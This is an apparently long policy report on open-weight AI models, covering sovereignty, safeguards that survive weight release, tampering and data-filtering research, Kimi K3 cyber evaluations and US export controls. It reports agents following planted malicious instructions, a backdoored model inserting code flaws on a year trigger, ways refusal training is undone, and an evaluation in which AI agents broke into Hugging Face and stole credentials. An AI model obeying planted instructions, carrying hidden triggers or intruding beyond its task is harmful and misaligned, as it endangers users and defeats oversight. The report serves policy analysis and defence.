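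A government that downloads a Chinese model also gets whatever the developer trained into it. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

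CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI abroad, so it is not a neutral judge. Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and short-sighted. Nine months later, he gave America's allies a reason to think the same about relying on American AI. CAISI's political motive does not make the results wrong, and researchers elsewhere can check them because the weights are public.

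In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found a less visible problem in DeepSeek's R1, which it ran on its own machines so that filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the results. R1 normally wrote code with serious security flaws 19% of the time. The figure rose to 27% when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not show that anyone had intended this, but suggested that it might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line.

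A developer could also sabotage a model deliberately. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and other institutions trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, so a hidden trigger can survive it. The experiment is not evidence that any Chinese developer has planted one.

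Owning the weights helps much more with open bias than with hidden triggers. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had fine-tuned to answer questions on subjects China censors. Perplexity could do this because it knew which subjects to test, but a ministry looking for a hidden trigger does not know which inputs to try.

The better defence is to limit the damage the model can do. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving AI agents only the permissions they need, separating them from other parts of the network and monitoring them closely enough to notice when something goes wrong. A ministry could also have a model from a different country review important code. These precautions make just as much sense for American models. Users of a hosted American model have even less chance of finding hidden behaviour, because they cannot examine the weights.

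### Guaranteed access and private copies

A state could instead ask for a promise of continued supply. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest agreements between governments with published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the supplier breaks the agreement. Such an agreement could give a state access to the best models, which a downloaded copy cannot guarantee. The developer would also keep the weights, so the agreement would weaken proliferation controls less than publication would.

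Such promises are hard to enforce. A company can promise to give notice, but it cannot promise to disobey its own government. Even if that government promises not to intervene, a later one may see the danger differently. These promises are most credible when breaking them would hurt the supplier, for instance because the other country controls something the supplier needs.

Britain has since had a smaller test of this kind. Its AI Security Institute had helped check Fable's safeguards before the launch. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), from the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, reports that in late September the White House asked American developers to stop giving the institute new models before release. The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to Mythos 5.1. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*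 (2026), from The Straits Times, reports that the administration had changed its mind by 11 October. The dispute concerned safety testing, not everyday use, and Britain regained access within weeks, but one of America's closest allies had still lost it at Washington's request.

A private copy under licence offers stronger protection. The developer would give a ministry the weights of a closed model, and the ministry would run them on its own machines and agree not to pass them on. The contract would have to rule out a remote switch or a licence key that expires, since either would make the copy as easy to revoke as a hosted model. It should also let the ministry fine-tune the model and keep using it if support ends.

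Export law is an obstacle to getting a private copy of a model. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for American export controls, because they are the technology itself. The US government therefore has a stronger legal case for blocking delivery of a copy than it had for blocking access to Fable. Developers may also refuse, since every additional site gives thieves another place to steal the weights. A state is more likely to get a private copy of a model slightly behind the frontier.

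| Arrangement | What a foreign government can still do | Who gets the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with guaranteed access | End access at once, if it is willing to break the promise | Only the developer |
| Licensed copy on local machines | Block delivery, or later stop updates and support | The developer and approved customers |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Stop its developers from publishing the next version | Anyone |

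A good private copy of a model's weights gives a state nearly as much independence as open weights do. Producer states that worry about open weights could therefore reduce demand for them by making private copies easier for allies to obtain.

### The Galileo comparison

Satellite navigation offers some evidence that countries doubt promises of access. The United States let civilians everywhere use its Global Positioning System (GPS) for free, but for years, until May 2000, it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. After that, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. The EU decided in 2002 to build its own system, Galileo, although most of its members were American allies. Russia revived its GLONASS system, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that allies never fully trust such assurances.

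The timing supports them, because Europe went ahead with Galileo after the United States had improved GPS. But European governments also wanted contracts for their space industry and a more accurate civilian service, so the decision does not show how much they distrusted GPS. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* offers broader support. It lists encryption, communications satellites and night-vision equipment among the technologies where strict American controls encouraged buyers and other countries to develop alternatives.

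In 2007 the United States made its promise more convincing by announcing that its next generation of GPS satellites would not have the feature that degraded the civilian signal. It could still jam signals locally, but it had given up one means of breaking its promise. Delivering a copy of a model's weights gives a similar assurance, because the recipient can keep running that model without having to trust the supplier's future intentions.

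Galileo also shows a risk of joint projects. Britain helped pay for the system, but after the vote to leave the EU, the other members decided Britain could no longer take part in developing the secure service for governments. A member of a European AI consortium could likewise end up dependent on its partners. If the consortium published its weights, a country that left would at least keep the current model.

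The comparison with Galileo makes independence in AI look easier than it is in one respect. Galileo needs new satellites and maintenance, but a navigation signal good enough for an ambulance today will still be good enough in ten years. A state that wanted its own equivalent of the leading AI models would have to keep up with costs that have been rising several times over each year. Galileo's high price is therefore a poor guide to the cost of full independence in AI. A downloaded model is far cheaper than Galileo but gives a state much less.

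### A layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several arrangements because no single one covers every risk. A state would negotiate access to frontier models, run less capable ones on domestic machines, keep open weights as a fallback and share larger computing projects with its neighbours. It would also train specialists and improve ordinary cybersecurity, which they think gives a poorer country more protection per pound than training a model. Important organisations would use at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer states, and regularly practise switching to the fallback.

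Using both American and Chinese suppliers spreads the risk of a cut-off, but a European defence ministry is unlikely to send its documents to a server in China. It could instead run a Chinese open-weight model on domestic servers, which would give it some of the same diversity without exposing its documents to foreign logging.

Britain shows how far a rich country can get with this approach. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power, and its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, enough to power at least 40 of the 64-accelerator systems described above, so electricity is not Britain's main problem in running a model the size of Kimi K3. But Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that one cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much power as Isambard-AI. British users also lost access to Fable in June, like everyone else.

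Whether a fallback is worth its cost depends heavily on how long a cut-off lasts. Suppose that a government would lose $1 million for each day without AI, that a local model could prevent 70% of the loss, and that keeping it ready costs $4 million a year including staff. In a 19-day cut-off like Fable's, it would save

19 × $1 million × 0.7 = $13.3 million

The fallback would then pay for itself only if the chance of such a cut-off were at least 30% a year. For a six-month cut-off, which would cost $180 million, a chance of about 3% would be enough. If the government also used the local model for everyday work, the fallback would be worth its cost at a lower chance of cut-off, because the model would be useful every year. Staff would also know how to run the system before they had to rely on it.

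## Which safeguards survive the release of weights, and how large the risk is

A government that downloads a model, like anyone else who does, gets the safeguards the developer put into the weights but not those the developer runs on its own servers. The danger to other countries therefore depends on how hard the safeguards in the weights are to remove, and on how much harm people could do with the model without them.

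### Safeguards around the model and inside it

| Safeguard | Where it works | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | On the provider's servers | The developer cannot see what people do with private copies |
| Account bans | On the provider's servers | A private copy needs no account |
| Filters on requests and answers | In software around the model | Users can leave them out |
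| Updates | On the provider's servers | Users can keep the old version |
| Refusal training | In the weights | It comes with every copy, but users can undo it |
| Removal of dangerous material from training data | In the weights | It lasts until someone teaches the model what is missing |
| Training to resist later changes | In the weights | It makes tampering slower, often by less than its inventors hoped |

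A developer can also build a hidden mark into the weights. Casper and colleagues explain that this helps investigators later identify which model somebody used. The mark does not prevent misuse, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends research on tracing harmful models because prevention alone is unreliable once weights are public.

### Refusal training

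Developers teach a model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so people who can change the weights can bring the harmful answers back.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably this happens, using 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. It limited how much general ability a model could lose, because a badly damaged model is little use to a criminal. It scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for specific and convincing help. For every model, including five that other researchers had hardened against tampering, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74.

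Criminals do not have to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face offers thousands of models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed, including hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Hossain and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A ministry that adapts a foreign model to its own documents should therefore test the adapted version, because the original developer's safety results may no longer apply.

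### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the data. For the others, software flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, which made up about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version restored flagged documents in the last stage of training if a small classifier rated them harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

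O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with a standard multiple-choice test of biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could guess, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the four options together. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores in other subjects did not fall.

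The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what models with safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not weaken the protection, which is useful for governments that want to adapt a model without making it more dangerous.

However, 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the tokens used to train the models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such attack would cost about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computing is cheap and expect the data to be the main obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost more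 than $200,000 to make. The protection should therefore work best against people without expertise. A trained microbiologist could probably assemble better data, but would also need the model less.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. The model may add little here, because a person who can find a paper can also read it. An agent that can find and combine hundreds of papers by itself may add more. Circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles the way a model processes a dangerous subject, helped against supplied documents, but no defence in the study withstood supplied documents combined with further training.

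Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it promising for open-weight models, and more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, but warns of high costs and sorting errors. Casper and colleagues cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering did not work. They regard its usefulness against hacking as an open question, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

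Some newer experiments suggest that filtering training data works better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about a thirtieth.

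Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in models trained on proteins instead of ordinary language. They left viral proteins out of the training data for models of up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models got worse at tasks involving viral proteins but did about as well on others, and this difference was greater in larger models. Restoring the largest model's lost performance still cost no more than about $80. Developers usually publish the weights of such specialised models, so this weakness matters in practice.

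### Making weights resist tampering

Researchers have also tried to train models so that later changes do less damage. Casper and colleagues find that the inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but other teams have needed only several hundred steps to break even the best defences.

A method from June 2026 does better than its predecessors but is far from secure. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), from a team mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes simulating an attack during training and teaching the model to stay safe afterwards. In the main experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave harmful answers to between 18% and 27% of requests after one kind of attack, depending on the test, compared with 39% to 59% with ordinary safety training.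 Against another kind of attack, the method lowered the rate on one test only from 76% to 71%.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression, again using medicine as the stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

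| Protection, in a model of about 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Removing whole documents | 0.10 million |
| The same, plus "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million |
| Removing individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Removing whole documents, plus suppression during training | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack took about 20 times as long as it did against filtering alone. The factor was only three in the smallest model, so this method also seems to work better in larger models. But the billion-parameter model was trained on roughly 20 billion tokens, and the attacker's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of that.

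Rathi and Radford's factor of 7,000 measures how little a model has learned about a subject, but these results show that such a model can still learn quickly from new data. Part of the quick recovery may come from learning the style of medical papers, because when the attack ended, Glarou and Jaggi's suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one.

Developers could also concentrate dangerous knowledge in one part of the weights and delete that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developer could then keep a full version for trusted users. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests this idea, but only on models of up to 254 million parameters and on harmless subjects.

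Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, so all of these methods remain unproven at the size that matters most. Developers of the largest open models have also published little about tampering. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

### The official assessment of Kimi K3

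Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint evaluation of the model's hacking ability, which they updated in August. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests AI models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with credit for intermediate stages. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target.

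The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It can use up to 100 million tokens.

The table compares Kimi K3 with the leading American hosted models and with GLM-5.2, which was the best open-weight model at hacking in June. The American average on ExploitBench comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage.

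| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws leading to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41 on average |
| Step reached in "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 on average | 11 on average | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

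Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2 but clearly worse than the American models. It completed one full attack, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude from this that it can by itself break into small, weakly defended company systems if somebody directs it to and gives it network access.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated network. How easily people could remove its refusals therefore hardly matters for this kind of misuse, because the refusals were not preventing such misuse even before the weights were public.

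UK AISI and CAISI call their evaluation preliminary, and the way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests they could run. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models. A real company would usually be harder to attack than the simulated network, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route for the attack that its designers had built in.

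Other limits could make the results too low. Once the weights are public, people can fine-tune the model for hacking or give it better tools, and the July scores do not measure how much this would help. The evaluators also ran the American models without the filters that ordinary customers face, so the comparison covers what the models can do, not what a criminal could get from each of them.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable over long hacking sessions than earlier open-weight models, although the model's search for new flaws led to no confirmed security impact. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that UK AISI also found that the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models shrank in 2026.

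### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models had to exploit real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material left in and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

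The cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. This suggests that most of the new hacking ability came from general skill at programming and working through long tasks. A developer could not remove that skill without ruining the product.

The cuts may also be less durable than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, it probably still contains whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot's scores are for the model as released and do not show how hard it would be to restore the missing ability.

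Even so, Moonshot measured a dangerous ability and accepted a lower score before publishing the weights. Other developers could do the same without waiting for a perfect safeguard.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already cause with existing tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if the same explanation is in every library. Estimates of marginal risk can depend heavily on which existing tools the developer compares the model with.

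Most criminals cannot obtain American models with their filters switched off, which make Kimi K3 look fairly harmless by comparison. In July, GLM-5.2 was a more realistic alternative to Kimi K3 for someone who wanted an unsupervised model, and Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 through the simulated attack. By October the alternatives had improved, and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% in Moonshot's test, higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hacker who could already use DeepSeek's model would have gained little from Moonshot's, even without the cuts.

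OpenAI used this kind of reasoning for gpt-oss in 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it delayed the release, fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks, and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard changes whenever anyone publishes a stronger model, and that no outsider oversaw the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

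The moving standard can hide a large total increase. Suppose that each of ten releases raises the expected harm from misuse by 4% compared with the release before it. Each increase looks small, but together they raise the harm by 48%, because

1.04¹⁰ ≈ 1.48

A developer who compared each model only with the previous one could approve all ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can add up. One remedy would be to compare every new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest rivals.

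Marginal risk is still what matters when deciding whether to release a particular model, since withholding it achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available. Marginal risk changes over time, so official advice can change without the earlier advice having been wrong. In 2024, as Toh and Jain recount, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but advised the government to develop the means to monitor them and act later. The open models available then could not have completed a 32-step attack on a network.

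### Documented misuse

The clearest measured harm from open weights is synthetic child sexual abuse material. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. Their finding concerns actual use, and these models are far smaller than the language models at the centre of most policy debates.

Researchers have tested what open-weight models can do in cyberattacks, but have not measured how much damage the models cause. Casper and colleagues cite versions fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Thousands of models without safeguards are available on Hugging Face, but many of their users have legal reasons for wanting a model that does not refuse. SANS, an organisation that trains security specialists, says that attackers are "likely" already using open-weight models to avoid commercial restrictions, which is a reasonable guess rather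 than a count of attacks.

Hosted models have been involved in serious incidents too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

No provider can monitor how a private copy of an open-weight model is used, so misuse is more likely to go unreported. The shortage of reported cases therefore does not show that open-weight models are safe, and a higher count for hosted models would not show that hosted models are more dangerous.

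Keeping a model closed gives its developer the means to control it, but the developer can still fail to do so, as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents entered through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face did not know at first which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the break-in during an evaluation. No customer had misused the models, and no weights had leaked.

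The biological risk is mostly a projection. In 2025 Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological or other weapons, and it added stronger protections as a precaution. Open-weight models have since passed the general ability that Opus 4 had then, and their users can run them without such protections. But general ability is a poor measure of how much a model would help someone make a weapon, which also takes materials and laboratory skill. *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of related biology, not success in a laboratory. Özcan and colleagues cite a warning in the International AI Safety Report that future open-weight models are likely to help moderately skilled people with cyberattacks or biological experiments. The Kimi K3 results make this forecast more credible for cyberattacks.

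The evidence therefore tends to be weaker for the more severe possible harms. Sexual abuse images are a documented harm, while the worst biological outcomes are projections. A government can reasonably act on a projection if proof might come only with a catastrophe, but it should say that it is relying on a projection.

### Why defenders want open weights

Hugging Face's investigation after the break-in is the best practical evidence that defenders need open weights. After hosted models blocked the work, the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside its systems.

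Hugging Face advises other organisations to have a capable model tested and ready on their own systems before an attack. It adds that this advice is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A government has an even stronger reason to prepare, because sending records of an attack on a ministry to a foreign provider could reveal state secrets.

Open weights also help safety researchers. For example, O'Brien and colleagues published the models from *Deep Ignorance* so that others could test the protection.

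Providers could meet part of the need by giving trusted defenders access to hosted models with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. For an organisation that qualifies, this would probably be better than a weaker open model. But defenders need approval before an emergency. A small hospital may never get it, and the June 2026 order showed that a foreign defender can lose it overnight.

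The Hugging Face case does not show that defenders need every new model to be open. GLM-5.2 was useful for reading logs although it scored only 24% on ExploitBench, so a model evidently does not have to be among the best at carrying out attacks to analyse them. Finding unknown flaws before attackers do is harder, and a stronger model would help defenders more with that, but it would also help attackers more, especially against organisations that are slow to repair their systems. The case for publishing weights is therefore strongest for models that are good at investigation and repair but add little to the attacks people can already make. Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro were an attempt to bring it closer to that profile, but they had limited effect, since the model could still complete 81% of the attack tasks.

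## United States controls on exporting and importing model weights

A government that wants to limit a model's spread has to either stop the weights from getting out or restrict who may use them afterwards. In January 2025 the United States issued an export rule for the weights of the most powerful models and abandoned it four months later. By July 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, and the argument in Washington was whether to let American companies use them.

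### How an export control works

Most American controls on civilian technology with military uses are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. An exporter first finds the item's classification number on a control list. That number, the destination and the recipient determine whether the exporter needs a licence. Some exports that would otherwise need one qualify for a standing exception. For the rest, the exporter applies to BIS, which reviews applications with a presumption of approval for some countries and of denial for others.

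Export licensing works reasonably well for a machine tool, which a seller ships to a particular buyer, and it can also work for weights that a company keeps on its own servers. But published weights have no particular buyer or destination for BIS to check, and American law does not try to control them. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that "published" software and technology fall outside the export regulations altogether. This exclusion is much older than today's AI models and lets researchers and publishers work without applying for export licences.

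### The AI Diffusion rule

The January 2025 rule, officially the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, would have imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. BIS created a classification number, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) reports that BIS considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. The threshold was about 15 times the compute used to train Switzerland's Apertus and a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

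Exporting such weights required a licence for every destination, but the exceptions depended on the country. The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, formed a top tier with few restrictions. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes formed the bottom tier, for which BIS would normally refuse licences. Most countries, including Switzerland, Poland, Singapore and India, were in between. BIS would normally refuse licences for them too, but companies based in top-tier countries could keep weights in secure data centres in these middle-tier countries.

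AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) banned windows around the servers in those data centres and required either constant guard patrols or an alarm with a 15-minute response. It also limited how fast data could leave through any connection that could leak the weights. But the same guidelines exempted "intentional publication", so a company bound by these rules could still legally post its weights on the internet.

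The rule also applied to closed weights that foreigners had trained abroad, if they had used chips subject to American export controls. Gibson Dunn expected this to cover nearly all advanced closed models, and doubted that BIS could enforce it. The rule could have given foreign developers a reason to publish their weights. For example, an Emirati laboratory that had trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a partner in Kenya, and BIS would probably have refused. Neither the laboratory nor its partner would have needed a licence if the laboratory had published the weights.

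For most countries that wanted their own AI, the limits on chips mattered more than the controls on model weights. From 2025 to 2027, each country in the middle tier could normally import chips with a combined processing performance of up to 790 million units, equivalent to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips for certain approved data centres did not count towards this limit. The limit was enough for several supercomputers the size of Switzerland's Alps, but well short of the 100,000-chip clusters companies were building for frontier training.

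### How one foreign release could shrink the controls

The exemption for published weights also covered closed models that a developer had built on published weights with limited extra training. Law firms disagree about the limit. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) puts it at 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever is higher, while ArentFox Schiff gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ or 25%. National adaptations would have stayed under either limit. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on another 150 billion tokens, the most that Poland's PLLuM used, takes about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the lower limit.

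Another clause exempted from the controls every closed model that was less powerful than the most powerful published one, with power measured by the number of operations used in training. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that this applied even to models above the 10²⁶ threshold. Suppose that three American companies have closed models above the threshold, and that the largest published model took only 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations. If a foreign laboratory then published a model that took 4 × 10²⁶, the clause would exempt any of the three companies' closed models that took fewer.

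| American closed model | Training operations | Before the foreign release | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Free to export |
| B | 3 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Free to export |
| C | 6 × 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |

The companies could now send models A and B to any country, including China, without a decision by BIS. The clause makes sense in terms of marginal risk, but it means that a rival government could remove most of an American security control by funding a single release. An American company could do the same, which would lift the control on its competitors' older models as well as its own.

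The clause was also unreliable because it measured a model's power by training operations. By the same rule of thumb as for Apertus, Kimi K3's initial training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than ten times as many as Apertus had. Moonshot has not disclosed the number, but it was probably much lower. If so, releasing Kimi K3 would not have lifted the controls on any model, even though Kimi K3 is almost certainly more capable than some closed models from 2025 that took several times as much computing power to train.

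### The withdrawal of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and later replace it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) criticizes the rule for burdening American innovation and harming relations with dozens of countries that it had given "second-tier status". Nvidia and other companies had also opposed the rule, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

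The withdrawal was therefore partly about foreign sovereignty, because the rule would have made middle-tier countries ask Washington before building large data centres. But American companies also wanted to sell those countries chips, and the announcement does not show which concern mattered more. Protecting open weights was not a reason to withdraw the rule, because it had exempted them.

Commerce had still not formally rescinded the Diffusion rule by mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026). GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the rule remains in the Code of Federal Regulations because Commerce had only begun the process of rescinding it. Pillsbury, a law firm, reports that GAO also considers the instruction not to enforce the rule to be a rule itself, one that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

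BIS has other powers over weights that a company has not published. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) points to its catch-all controls, which can require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item because of its intended user or use. BIS can also write to a single company, as Commerce did to Anthropic in June 2026. None of these powers applies to weights that are already public. It is less clear whether such a letter could stop an American company from publishing weights, and a court might well treat it as a restriction on speech.

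### From the NTIA report to the AI Action Plan

In a 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, advised monitoring open weights without yet restricting them. The report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* weighs two effects on American power. Rival states could use American open models for military research and avoid much of the cost of training their own, which would undermine controls on chips. But open models could strengthen alliances and lead other countries to build on American technology. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that supported open models.

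OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted state-linked hackers who were using its hosted models, and that it could not have done so if they had been running the weights on their own hardware. NTIA added that these hackers had chosen closed models even though open ones were available. That was a fair point in 2024, but open models were much weaker then, so it is a poor guide to what hackers would choose now.

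The report also assumed that the United States was the main source of good open models. It observed that many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries. That is no longer true, so American restrictions on publishing would affect the world's supply of open weights less today than in 2024.

The Trump administration kept NTIA's preference for openness but tied it more closely to international competition. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and that the United States should have leading open models founded on American values. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models, and proposed giving start-ups and universities better access to computing power. Özcan and colleagues object that the US government adopted this goal without addressing most of the risks.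 The plan treated other countries' demand for independence as an opportunity, since a government that builds its services on an American open model is less likely to build them on a Chinese one.

### The July 2026 debate

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 made competition from China hard to ignore. Reports soon suggested that some American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, more than 200 companies and other organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement against prohibiting open weights. The signatories included Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and many start-ups, along with Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, investors that lobby for start-ups under the name "Little Tech".

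Most of the statement's arguments are commercial. Open weights let a start-up build a product without training a model or paying frontier prices for every task, and they make it easier for customers to leave a supplier. The signatories also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accept that nobody can recall published weights.

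The statement also refers to sovereignty, but mainly to mean American organisations' control over their own data and models. It does not discuss foreign governments that want protection from an American cut-off. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came closer to that concern in a post promoting the letter. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that every country would build AI and that open models "enable sovereignty". Nvidia has an obvious interest in promoting this view, because a country that runs its own models needs chips to run them on.

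OpenAI's signature was consistent with what it had told NTIA. It sells hosted models and also publishes gpt-oss, and a company can want the freedom to do both while believing that hosting gives it more control. The main opposing case came from Anthropic, which did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that open weights help competition and give customers more control, and he also opposed a ban. But he rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending the public against it could take years.

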